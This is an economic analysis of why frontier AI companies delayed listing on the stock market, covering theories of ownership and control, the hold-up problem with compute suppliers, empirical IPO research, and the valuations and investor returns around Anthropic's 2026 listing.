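A company that sells shares privately usually has to accept a few large investors, who have good reason to watch it closely. An investor with 10% of the shares gets a tenth of the benefit from catching a mistake, while someone with a few hundred shares gets almost nothing and leaves the work to others. Pagano and Röell (1998), in *The Choice of Stock Ownership Structure*, argue that a controlling shareholder may list the company to avoid too much monitoring, since a listing spreads the outside shares among many holders. They predict that companies needing more outside money have a stronger incentive to list.

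Frontier AI companies needed enormous amounts of outside money and still delayed going public. Perhaps large investors didn't bother the founders much, or the founders found ways to limit oversight without going public. A private company can, for instance, sell non-voting shares or divide a funding round among many investors.

Managers of listed companies often complain that the stock market makes them favour short-term profits. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that this can happen even when investors see through inflated earnings, although many economists had argued that managers would then have no reason to inflate them. Investors use current earnings to forecast future ones, and a manager can raise current earnings by cutting investments that outsiders can't see, such as extra attention to clients. Investors expect some of this and discount every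 company's reported earnings. A manager who refuses to cut good investments still gets the discount, which makes her company look worse than it is, so managers keep cutting them.

Stein's model shows how large the sacrifice can be. Let π be the fraction of their shares that managers will soon sell at the market price, α the weight that investors give to current earnings, and r the discount rate. Managers keep raising this year's earnings until one more dollar now costs the company this many dollars next year:

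(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

At a discount rate of 10%, a manager who plans to sell none of her shares gives up at most $1.10 next year for a dollar today, which is efficient. If she plans to sell 10% of her shares and investors can infer nothing about the future from current earnings, so that α is zero, she gives up as much as $1.22. If α is 0.5, she gives up as much as $1.83.

Startups usually have a low α, because their value depends on products that don't exist yet. Stein repeats a joke among analysts of young technology companies that they don't worry about current earnings until those earnings turn positive. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, so it may have listed just as pressure over current earnings was starting.

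The model also suggests that managers under pressure would be more likely to cut safety testing than spending on data centres. Investors can see a data centre in the accounts and recognise it as an investment, but they can't easily separate safety testing from ordinary operating costs.

Staying private only partly protects a company from pressure to raise short-term profits. Stein treats the need to sell new shares as a source of that pressure, and OpenAI and Anthropic have sold them repeatedly. But large private investors can see why profits fell, and managers have no published quarterly results to make look better.

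*Incentives to Innovate and the Decision to Go Public or Private* (Ferreira, Manso and Silva, 2010) also concludes that private ownership suits companies exploring new ideas. Outsiders know less about a private company, so insiders who get bad news can sell before the price reflects it. This makes insiders more willing to risk failure, but people who buy their shares, for example in a tender offer, may pay too much.

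### Dividing control between founder and investor

A contract between a founder and an investor can't cover everything that might happen to an AI company over ten years, but it can say who will decide what to do in the cases it leaves out. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) studies how the founder and the investor should divide that power. In the paper's model, the investor cares only about money. The founder also cares about private benefits, which only she receives, such as her reputation or the satisfaction of seeing the project succeed.

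Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, illustrates the model with a founder who owns 10% of a project and personally values continuing it at $100. If closing the project would save $200, she would still continue, because her share of the saving is only $20. The investor would close it, which is better for the two of them combined. If closing it would save only $80, continuing is better overall, but the investor would still close it.

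Aghion and Bolton conclude that control should depend on events, with the investor deciding when money matters most and the founder deciding when private benefits do. The investor must also expect to recover her money, so a founder must give up more control if he needs a lot relative to what the company can reliably pay back. Hart uses this to explain why venture capitalists get fewer rights in late rounds, when most companies need less money relative to their prospects.

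Frontier AI companies needed more money in each late round, and their future income remained uncertain. The model therefore predicts that late investors would gain control, unless they were so optimistic that they saw little need for it.

Two of the model's assumptions fit these companies badly. One is that the founder has no money of her own, which was never true of Elon Musk. The other is that only the interests of the founder and the investor count, so the model leaves out the harm an accident could do to people outside the company.

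### When votes and ownership come apart

A company can attach most of the votes to a small group of shares and sell the rest with few votes or none. The person who controls the company then makes decisions for all shareholders but bears little of the cost of those decisions.

Suppose a controller owns a fraction *a* of the company. A decision would give her a private benefit *B* and reduce the company's value by *L*. Her own part of the loss is *aL*, so she goes ahead whenever

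*aL* < *B*, which is the same as *L* < *B*/*a*.

If the controller owns 2% of the company and it loses $10 billion, she bears $0.2 billion of the loss and the other shareholders bear $9.8 billion. She will accept the loss if the private benefit is worth more than $0.2 billion to her. If she owned half the company, the benefit would have to be worth more than $5 billion.

| Controller's stake | Largest loss she accepts for a $1 billion benefit | Loss minus benefit |
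|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 billion | $0 |
| 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| 2% | $50 billion | $49 billion |

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, derived this pattern and stressed that the costs rise at an increasing rate as the stake shrinks. The largest acceptable loss grows by about 2% when a stake falls from 50% to 49%, but by 50% when it falls from 3% to 2%.

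Each private round dilutes the controller's stake, so after many rounds she can hold a small share of the company yet keep all her power if the share classes protect her votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, expected such controllers to become more common. On the podcast *The Voice of Corporate Governance*, they argued that a 2025 change to Delaware company law makes it easier for controllers to sell shares while keeping their votes.

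The private benefit in this calculation could be a contract for another business the controller owns, the prestige of building the world's largest data centre, or a lower risk of a catastrophe she wants to prevent. Suppose she delays a new model by six months for more safety testing, which costs shareholders $10 billion. With a 2% stake, she will do this if she values the added safety at more than $0.2 billion; with a 50% stake, the threshold is $5 billion. A founder with voting control and a small stake can therefore waste shareholders' money or spend it on safety. She may also release a model too early for the glory of being first, since with a 2% stake she bears only 2% of the fall in the company's value if something goes wrong.

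Whether the gap does good or harm depends partly on how it affects people who own no shares. If the six-month delay prevents $30 billion of damage to them, it has a net benefit of $10 billion, but a company run only for its shareholders might refuse it.

However, some safety spending does not reduce profits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to other businesses. An unsafe model imposes costs on those businesses, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally raises the provider's investment in safety. A controller's spending on safety therefore imposes a loss on shareholders only when it exceeds what customers will pay for.

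In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani argue that founders value control because it lets them pursue a strategy they believe will earn unusually high returns, not mainly because it lets them benefit at other shareholders' expense. Shareholders gain from being unable to stop the founder if she is right, but they also can't replace her if she is wrong.

A controller can't always go as far as the formula allows. Other shareholders may sue her, and new investors may refuse to fund the company. Existing investors can also offer to pay her to stop. If the private benefit in the $10 billion example is $0.5 billion, she gains $0.3 billion by going ahead, so the others could pay her $1 billion to stop and still be far better off. A few large private investors might negotiate such a payment, but millions of small shareholders probably couldn't, so the gap may matter more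 after a listing. A controller who acts out of conviction might refuse the money.

Buyers can also protect themselves by paying less. In *Ownership Structures and the Decision to Go Public*, Bebchuk and Zingales describe the usual view that the price at a listing reflects the ownership structure, so the founder bears its costs. If buyers of a $1 trillion company expect a controller to cost them $10 billion, they will pay 1% less. The discount protects buyers only against losses they foresee, and it does not protect people outside the company.

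### How a supplier gains influence without votes

A strategic investor with no votes can still be hard to refuse if it also supplies computing power, because of what economists call the hold-up problem. *Going Headless?* (2026) summarises the economist Oliver Williamson's account, in which some investments are valuable mainly within one relationship. A company that has made such investments would lose much of their value by leaving, and the other side can use this to demand better terms.

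*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) gives an example. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the product, and a court can't verify the adaptation, so the two can't make the price depend on it. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing. The seller foresees this and doesn't adapt the product, so they miss a net gain of $4,000.

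In AI, the company buying the computing power is often the exposed side. Data centres are probably AI developers' largest input cost, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), and a developer may spend years fitting its software to one supplier's chips. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2026) says that a cloud company becomes "part of the product" if the next models run best on its chips.

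Suppose switching suppliers would cost an AI company $3 billion in new software and lost time. When the contract comes up for renewal, the current supplier can demand terms up to $3 billion worse than its competitors offer. It might ask for a higher price, exclusivity, or early access to new models. ProMarket warns that cloud providers that combine financing with exclusivity rights can reshape a market without buying any companies.

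Rival suppliers weaken this influence. If the AI company already runs its models on two suppliers' chips, moving work between them might cost only $0.3 billion, so neither supplier can demand much more than that. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) reaches the similar result that developers who build on AI platforms invest more when they can take their work elsewhere or have more bargaining power. Anthropic uses both Amazon and Google, so each should have less influence over it than a sole supplier would. But a chip shortage restores some of this influence, because the company can't switch to a supplier with no spare chips.

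A cloud company that builds data centres for one AI company also depends on that customer, unless other customers would rent the centres. Others would do so while computing power is scarce, but in a glut the AI company would have the stronger bargaining position.

An investor that sells computing power may also want the AI company to buy too much of it. Suppose a supplier owns 15% of an AI company and makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of computing it sells. If the AI company wastes $1 billion on the supplier's computing, the supplier loses $150 million as a shareholder and gains $400 million as a seller. The supplier profits from waste only while its percentage stake is smaller than its profit margin, and the AI company's other shareholders still want to avoid the waste. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that spending discipline "disappears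 entirely" when investor and supplier are the same.

### Predictions that evidence can test

Stein's model predicts that a listing puts more pressure on a founder, while Pagano and Röell's predicts less scrutiny. Both could be right about the same company, if its managers worry about the share price and its scattered shareholders ask few questions. Pagano and Röell's prediction probably fits better when a founder holds most of the votes, because the founder then doesn't have to fear a takeover, one of the main sources of pressure in Stein's model.

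The theories also differ on what a company does when it needs a lot of money. Pagano and Röell expect it to list, Aghion and Bolton expect it to give investors more control, and the secrecy theory gives it a reason to keep raising money privately. Many older theories assumed that private money would run out. The consultancy Ankura notes that only public markets used to be deep enough for the rounds a growing company needed, and that Amazon listed about three years after its founding. Private markets are now deep enough for OpenAI to raise $122 billion in one round.

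| Theory | Prediction | Assumption that fits AI companies badly |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy (Bhattacharya and Ritter) | Private investors learn much more than the public before a listing | Investors have no stake in competitors |
| Cost of informing investors (Chemmanur and Fulghieri) | Private investors earn extra for concentrated risk; well-known companies list | Private investors can't spread their risk |
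| Monitoring (Pagano and Röell) | Companies that need more money list sooner; scrutiny of the controller then falls | Large sums must come from investors with real power |
| Short-term pressure (Stein) | Listed companies cut long-term spending that investors can't see | Founders can lose control in a takeover |
| Control rights (Aghion and Bolton) | Investors gain control when a company needs more money relative to its reliable income | Founders have no wealth, and decisions affect no outsiders |
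| Votes and ownership (Bebchuk and colleagues) | Controllers with smaller stakes impose larger losses on shareholders, through waste or for safety | Controllers want only benefits for themselves |
| Hold-up (Williamson) | Suppliers have more influence where switching is costly, and less where competitors have spare capacity | Only one side depends on the other |

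## What statistical studies of private and listed companies found

Economists have tested several of these predictions on thousands of companies, nearly all of them far smaller than OpenAI. The effect of listing is hard to isolate because companies choose whether to list, so listed and private companies would differ even if listing changed nothing. For example, many companies list just after a breakthrough, and their next product will probably look worse by comparison whether they list or not. The more convincing studies therefore use an event outside the companies' control, such as a new law or a fall in the stock market, that made some of them more or less likely to list.

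### Whether the 1996 law kept companies private

In *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (2018), Ewens and Farre-Mensa studied how the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 affected venture-backed US startups. The Act made it easier to raise private funding across state lines. They expected it to help late-stage startups (Series C or later) more than early-stage ones, which need less money and usually find it nearby. So they measured how each group's fundraising changed between 1994 and 1998, and subtracted the early-stage change from the late-stage change. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in venture investing during the internet boom.

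After the Act, late-stage rounds became 4.5 percentage points more likely to include an investor from another state, relative to early-stage rounds. They also became 6.2 points more likely to rank among the largest quarter of all rounds. Funds that invest in late-stage startups grew 40% more than early-stage funds did.

This comparison is fair only if the two groups would have moved together without the Act. They had moved together before it, and when Ewens and Farre-Mensa repeated the test as if the law had passed one or two years earlier, they found no effect. The increase in out-of-state investors came from states that had not already aligned their rules with other states', where the Act changed the most. These results are good evidence that the Act increased the supply of private money.

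The evidence that the Act kept companies private is weaker. *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 26% of startups that raised their first money in 1994 went on to list, compared with 2% to 3% of those that started raising in 2000 or later. A few more out-of-state investors can't account for a fall that large, and the internet bubble burst in between. The 2018 version of Ewens and Farre-Mensa's paper called deregulation "a key driver" of the decline in IPOs, but they later called the Act "one of a number of factors", which fits their results better.

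Private money replaced much of what the stock market used to provide. Startups at least four years old raised $1.3 billion privately in 1995 and $33 billion in 2015. Among startups that raised more than $150 million within seven years of their first venture round, 83% of those that started before the Act took effect had listed to raise it, compared with 42% of those that started afterward. Anthropic's Series H alone was more than 400 times that threshold.

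Ewens and Farre-Mensa also asked whether founders stay private by choice. The best startups both leave their founders with larger stakes and list more often, so a simple comparison of stakes and listings can't answer this. They therefore studied differences in stakes that came from luck in where and when founders first raised money. Some founders started when their state's pension funds were rich and had boards inclined to invest locally. Venture money was plentiful there, and those founders gave up less of their companies. Their companies were less likely to list or be sold within seven years.

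The result is uncertain because plentiful local money may also have funded weaker startups, which would have listed less often anyway. But it agrees with a survey by Brau and Fawcett (2006), in which finance chiefs said the main reason for staying private was to keep control. That reason is weaker for founders who can keep control after listing, as Anthropic's co-founders did.

### Why fewer companies list

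An average of 310 companies a year listed in the United States from 1980 to 2000, but only 99 a year did from 2001 to 2012. *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?* (Gao, Ritter and Zhu, 2013) shows that small companies account for most of the fall. Listings by companies with annual sales under $50 million dropped from 165 a year to 28, while listings by larger companies fell by about half. The total amount raised hardly changed, at about $28 billion a year after adjusting for inflation.

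Their explanation is that a small company now often earns more as part of a large one, which can bring a product to market faster. In *Re-Energizing the IPO Market* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2013), Ritter summarizes this as a choice between being big and being small, not between private and public markets. xAI is a poor example of the pattern because the larger company it joined was still private and Musk controlled both.

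Many people had instead blamed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which raised compliance costs for listed companies. Gao and colleagues tested both explanations with quarterly IPO numbers, adjusting for market conditions and the size of the economy. The Act should have caused a drop in listings after 2002, whereas a gradual loss of small companies' advantages should have caused a steady decline. They found a steady decline and almost no separate effect after 2002. In 2007 the SEC eased some of the rules for small companies, but their listings did not recover. These results give reason to doubt that the SEC's 2026 proposals for lighter reporting would lead many more companies to go public.

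The test provides stronger evidence against Sarbanes-Oxley as the cause than for the alternative explanation. A steady trend could result from any gradual change, including the growth of private funding, and Gao and colleagues call their evidence "largely indirect".

Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2015), in *The U.S. listing gap*, predicted how many listed companies each country should have, given its wealth and how well its laws protect investors. The United States had far fewer than predicted. A technological change that made small companies less viable everywhere would not easily explain this gap, because other rich countries should have lost listings too. The paper attributes 54% of the gap to a shortage of new listings and 46% to companies leaving the market, mainly because other companies bought them.

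A 2025 update, *Are There Too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?* (Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues), estimates that the gap between the predicted and actual number of US listed companies grew from 5,420 in 2012 to 7,162 in 2023. The actual number rose slightly over those years, from 4,102 to 4,315, but the number predicted by the model rose by about 1,950.

By a simpler measure, the number of listed companies per million people, the gap between the United States and other developed countries narrowed instead. In 2012 the United States had 13.1 and other developed countries had 31.2. By 2023 the figures were 12.9 and 24.5, which reduced the difference from about 18 to 12, although changes in the databases may explain part of the narrowing. The United States still has unusually few listed companies, but it is less clear that its position has worsened since 2012.

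In *Merger-Driven Listing Dynamics* (2023), Eckbo and Lithell argue that most of the missing companies never left public ownership. When a listed company buys a startup, the buyer's shareholders own part of the startup too. Once they count such acquisitions around the world, almost the whole US decline disappears, and the gap is no longer statistically significant in any year from 1991 to 2020.

This way of counting is more useful for small investors, and it suggests that the fall in listings exaggerates how much they lost. They lose out when companies stay both private and independent, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Such companies have become more common. According to NBER, 11% of the startups that first raised money in 1992 were still private ten years later, compared with 26% of those that started in 2006.

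### Age and value at listing

Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, a co-author of the IPO study above, keeps statistics on US listings. His *Initial Public Offerings* (2025) shows that the median company was 8 years old when it listed in the 1980s, 5 in the boom of 1999 and 2000, and 11 between 2001 and 2025. In 2025 the median was 12. Ritter calculates age by subtracting the year of founding from the year of listing. By that method, Anthropic was 5 when it listed, and OpenAI will be 12 if it lists in 2027.

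Value changed far more than age, as Ritter's figures for technology companies show. Market values here are in the dollars of each year.

| Year | Median age | Median annual sales (2024 dollars) | Median market value after first day | Profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 6.5 | $64 million | $64 million | 91% |
| 1996 | 7 | $33 million | $138 million | 47% |
| 2012 | 9.5 | $154 million | $686 million | 43% |
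| 2025 | 12 | $90 million | $3.0 billion | 24% |

Between 1996 and 2025, the median value of technology companies going public grew roughly tenfold after inflation, but their median sales grew less than threefold. Larger businesses therefore account for only part of the increase in value, and the rest came from investors paying more for each dollar of sales. A public buyer in 2025 had missed more growth in value than one in 1996, and was also paying more for any growth that remained.

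### How companies change after they list

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that completed a listing with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Both groups had wanted to list, which removes much of the selection problem. But some companies withdraw because of bad news about their own products, so Bernstein used changes in the Nasdaq index over the two months after each filing. When the index falls, more companies withdraw, for reasons that have little to do with their research.

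Suppose, in an invented example, that 90% of companies that file to list complete the listing if the market then rises, and 70% if it falls. Other inventors later cite a company's patents 8.2 times on average if it filed before a rise, and 8.6 times if it filed before a fall. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the 20-point difference in listing caused the 0.4 difference in citations. Listing therefore reduces a company's average by 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2 citations.

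Third Way's *Innovators Dilemma IPO or No* reports Bernstein's estimate as a 40% decline in quality innovations over the five years after listing. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The listed companies made up some of the loss by hiring new people and buying outside technology. Stanford GSB (2013) notes that Google bought 100 companies after listing, and describes the study as covering technology companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003.

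A falling market can also harm a company directly by making it harder to raise money, but this probably doesn't explain the result. It should have hurt the companies that stayed private, yet their inventions held up better.

The finding fits the theory that private ownership suits exploration, but frontier AI companies differ in important ways from the companies Bernstein studied. The method measures the effect of listing on companies whose plans to list depended on two months of share prices, and a company with $131 billion in hand is less likely to be one of them. AI companies also keep many of their best methods secret, so patents would be a poor measure of their work. It is easier to imagine inventors leaving an AI company after it lists, because rich employees could then sell their shares more readily. However, OpenAI's tender offers already let staff sell, so some of them may leave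 before it lists.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) tested whether the stock market makes companies invest too little. It compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested substantially more relative to their assets, and they raised investment more when their opportunities improved.

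Matching can't remove differences that the data don't record, such as how ambitious the owners are, so Asker and colleagues also checked where the difference between private and listed companies was largest. It was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as Stein's model of short-term pressure predicts. They also followed companies that raised no new money when they listed and did so only to let existing owners sell shares. These companies too became less responsive to new opportunities.

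In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, Gilje and Taillard (2016) found the opposite in the natural gas industry, where they could observe individual drilling projects. Private companies responded less than listed ones when opportunities improved. When a new field needed a lot of capital, they tended to sell it to a listed company instead of drilling it.

The two results are compatible if listing brings both money and pressure. Frontier AI resembles gas drilling in its need for capital, but OpenAI and Anthropic could raise enough privately to keep their most expensive projects. That removes much of the disadvantage Gilje and Taillard found for private companies, but not the pressure Asker and colleagues found on listed ones. Neither study tests the prediction most relevant to AI safety, Stein's prediction that managers cut spending investors can't see, because both measure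 spending on physical assets, which investors can see.

### How private valuations overstate what companies are worth

A valuation is calculated as if every share were worth as much as the newest ones, which often carry rights that the others lack. The small company in the earlier example has 75 common shares and 25 preferred shares. The preferred holders paid $4 per share and get their money back first. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to pay $50 or $600 for the company.

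| Sale price | Each preferred share receives | Each common share receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $2 | $0 |
| $600 | $6 | $6 |
| Average | $4 | $3 |

The investors paid a fair price for their own shares, but the reported valuation of $400 is 23% higher than the $325 that all the shares together are worth.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, made this calculation for 135 US companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, using the terms in their legal filings. The reported valuations were on average 48% above the paper's estimates of fair value. By those estimates, 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion. Some terms were much stronger than a right to be repaid first. About 15% of the companies guaranteed recent investors a minimum return in an IPO, and 24% let them block a listing at a low price.

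The 48% estimate comes from a pricing model and depends on assumptions about how much company values fluctuate and when investors will be able to sell. The direction of the error is therefore more certain than its size. A trillion-dollar valuation can be too high for the same reason as a billion-dollar one.

A good chance of a successful listing reduces the error, because preferred shares normally convert to common shares at that point and lose their protection. For a company close to listing at a higher price, the reported valuation may be nearly right. The people most at risk are employees and small investors who buy common shares years before a listing, at a price that someone else paid for preferred shares.

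### What mutual funds get when they buy private shares

Mutual funds are one of the few ways small investors can invest in private companies. Chernenko, Lerner and Zeng (2021), in *Mutual Funds as Venture Capitalists?*, studied funds that invest in highly valued startups and the contracts behind those investments. Mutual funds repay savers on demand, so stakes they can't sell quickly are a risk. They found that larger funds and funds with a more stable base of savers were more likely to take that risk.

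The contracts reflect the same need for cash. Rounds that included mutual funds tended to give investors stronger rights to be repaid and more protection in an IPO, but the funds were less likely than venture capital firms to have a board seat. These associations don't show that the funds caused the terms, since funds may choose companies that already offer them. Still, they suggest that when Fidelity or T. Rowe Price joins a round, as both did in Anthropic's Series H, small savers gain a little exposure to the company but probably not much influence over it.

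Mutual funds also supplied little of the new money. Investors other than venture capital firms put $32 billion into late-stage startups in 2015, up from $1.5 billion in 1996, and mutual funds' share of that money never exceeded 15%, according to Ewens and Farre-Mensa. The growth of private markets gave institutions and rich families far more access than it gave ordinary savers.

### Companies with unequal votes

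Founders increasingly keep extra votes when their companies list. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, as did 37 of all 90 companies that listed. Between 1980 and 2025, the proportion was about 10% for both groups.

Ritter also measured returns over the three years after the first day of trading. The table compares them with the whole market and with established companies of similar size and ratio of accounting value to market value. Differences are in percentage points.

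| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Compared with similar companies | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, several share classes | 309 | +18.6 | +13.8 |
| Technology, one share class | 3,025 | −2.4 | −15.4 |
| Other, several share classes | 615 | −12.1 | −17.1 |
| Other, one share class | 5,304 | −13.8 | −25.8 |

The technology companies with unequal votes may have done better because they were more promising to begin with. Founders of unusually promising companies can demand extra votes because investors are eager to buy. Outside technology, companies with unequal votes performed almost the same as similar companies without them.

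The two groups of technology companies also tended to go public at different times. By Ritter's yearly counts, 77% of those with one share class went public before 2001, compared with 38% of those with several. Comparing each company with others trading at the same time reduces this problem, but it doesn't remove the differences between the internet bubble and the 2010s.

Returns are also a poor test of how control arrangements affect a company's value, because buyers who expect a founder to waste money pay less for their shares and can still earn a normal return. The gains in Ritter's table show that these companies did better than investors had expected, but their control arrangements may still have reduced their value.

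Studies of valuations avoid this by comparing what investors pay for companies with and without unequal votes. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, found that companies with several share classes start out more valuable than similar companies with one, but that this advantage fades in the years after listing. Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking Around Too Long?*, found the same pattern. They also found that these companies' profit margins, innovation and productivity fall behind as they age, which may explain the pattern. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, presented a comparison limited to companies with unequal votes. Seven or more years after listing, companies that gave their founders permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to those whose extra votes had an expiry date.

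Selection affects these studies too, since founders who agree to an expiry date on their special votes may be more confident or more careful than those who don't. But the studies' findings agree with one another, and they don't contradict Ritter, whose data on returns stop after three years. Special votes seem most useful while the founder's judgement is the company's main advantage, which it may not remain.

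Anthropic's arrangement has no fixed end date. The co-founders' controlling share disappears only after the entity that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That could take decades, so the studies of older companies are more relevant to Anthropic than the three-year returns.

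### Companies larger than any in the samples

Poor returns after an IPO are mostly a problem for small companies. In Ritter's figures by company size (2026), companies with annual sales below $1 billion trailed similar stocks by 9.6 percentage points over three years, while the 835 companies with higher sales did about as well as similar stocks. SpaceX and Anthropic both have annual sales above $1 billion.

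Among venture-backed companies with sales above $100 million, investors who bought at the offering price earned 81% on average over three years, while those who bought at the end of the first day of trading earned 51%. Small investors who can't get shares in the offering therefore miss a large part of the average gain.

Averages over four decades hide large differences between periods. Technology companies with venture backing beat similar stocks by 6.3 points when measured from 1980, but trailed them by 26.6 points when measured from 1999, according to Ritter's technology tables (2026). Companies that listed in years with many listings have often done badly. Those that listed in 1999, for example, lost 48% over the next three years, Fortune (2026) reports from the same data.

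Ritter adds in Daily Sabah's *SpaceX IPO frenzy masks weak track record of hot market debuts* that the companies with the highest prices relative to sales tend to do worst. This pattern is harder to apply to Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost four times its revenue for all of 2025. A company growing this fast looks more expensive relative to its past year's sales than to its current rate of sales.

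The largest difference is size. The 90 companies that listed in 2025 were together worth $442 billion after their first day of trading, less than half of Anthropic's last private valuation. SpaceX's initial valuation of $1.77 trillion was higher than the combined value of the 311 companies that listed in the record year of 2021, even after adjusting for inflation. PitchBook's *Mega IPOs Could Threaten 2026 IPO Class* (2026) suggested early in the year that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic could create more value than all venture-backed IPOs since 2000 combined.

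Ritter's method starts to fail at that size because it compares each new company with an established one of similar value, and very few listed companies are worth more than $1 trillion. An investor could spread her money over hundreds of ordinary IPOs and expect a return near the average, but there are only three of these companies. Even after they have all traded for three years, economists will have only three results, from the same industry and the same few years.

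## What valuations and ownership records show about who gained

By the morning of 4 December 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion more than investors had paid into it. About two-thirds of that gain arose before the listing, and buyers in the public offering have received less than 3% of the total gain.

### Valuations round by round

The table gives valuations at the main rounds, share sales and listings. Most of the figures for 2023 and 2024 come from press reports of the deals.

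| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI and SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $29 billion | xAI founded |
| First half of 2024 | $18 billion | $86 billion (tender offer) | xAI $24 billion |
| Late 2024 | – | $157 billion | xAI about $50 billion; SpaceX $350 billion |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $300 billion | xAI $80 billion |
| Second half of 2025 | $183 billion | $500 billion (tender offer) | SpaceX $800 billion |
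| February–March 2026 | $380 billion | $852 billion | xAI $250 billion; SpaceX $1 trillion |
| May–June 2026 | $965 billion | – | SpaceX with xAI $1.77 trillion (listing) |
| October–November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion (listing) | $1.25 trillion (round still open) | – |

Sales growth can account for all of the recent rise in Anthropic's valuation. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) reports annualised revenue of $14 billion at the February 2026 round and $47 billion at the May round. The valuation was 27 times annualised revenue in February, about 21 times in May, and about 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue at the listing. In Ritter's long-run figures for technology listings, by contrast, investors paid increasing amounts for each dollar of sales.

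The $1.5 trillion figure includes shares that Anthropic has not issued yet. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares make up 14.6% of the company, so about 13.3 billion shares existed at the offering. At $83 each, they were worth $1.1 trillion. Amazon can get another 1.5 billion shares by converting its remaining notes, and employees hold options and other awards covering 2.9 billion shares. Including these, there are 17.7 billion shares worth $1.47 trillion. Private valuations normally include such shares, so $1.5 trillion is the right figure to compare with May's $965 billion valuation.

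Anthropic's share price has swung widely since the listing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price. They closed that day at $97.17 and the next at $88.91. The following week they fell as low as $73.85, then rebounded to $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On the morning of 4 December they reached a new high of $124.17 and quickly fell to $114.44, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). Someone who bought at the first day's opening price was down by a third within about a week and up 3% at $114.44 on 4 December.

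SpaceX closed its first day of trading 19% above its offer price of $135. On 5 August, its shares fell nearly 13% after the market opened, a loss 每日经济新闻 put at $210 billion. Together, the percentage and dollar losses imply a remaining value of about $1.4 trillion, a fifth below the valuation at listing.

### What an early investor's money became

An early investor's return depends on the valuation at entry, the valuation at the listing, and how much the company diluted her in between:

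multiple = listing valuation × (1 − later dilution) ÷ entry valuation

Suppose an investor buys shares when the company is valued at $60 billion, new shares later reduce her percentage stake by a quarter, and the company goes public at $1.5 trillion. Her shares are then worth 18.75 times what she paid (1,500 × 0.75 ÷ 60). Dividing one valuation by the other gives 25, which overstates that multiple by a third because it ignores dilution.

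The example is close to a real case. The venture firm Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion round in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, recounts. Anthropic then sold about 7.1% of itself in its Series F, 7.9% in Series G, 6.7% in Series H, and 7.8% in the listing and the private sale alongside it. An investor who took part only in the March 2025 round kept

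0.929 × 0.921 × 0.933 × 0.922 = 0.736

of her original percentage, a dilution of 26%. Her multiple at the offer price was therefore about 18. The same method gives estimates for the later rounds.

| Round | Valuation | Multiple at $83 (offer price) | Multiple at $114.44 (4 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| Series F, September 2025 | $183 billion | 6.5 | 8.9 |
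| Series G, February 2026 | $380 billion | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $965 billion | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Public offering, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | 1.0 | 1.4 |

These multiples are probably a little high, because the method ignores shares that Anthropic promised to staff and other investors between rounds. The multiples can be checked against Amazon's notes, which convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year Amazon bought them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, the notes with the lower conversion price were worth about 40 times what Amazon paid for them, and the others about 16 times.

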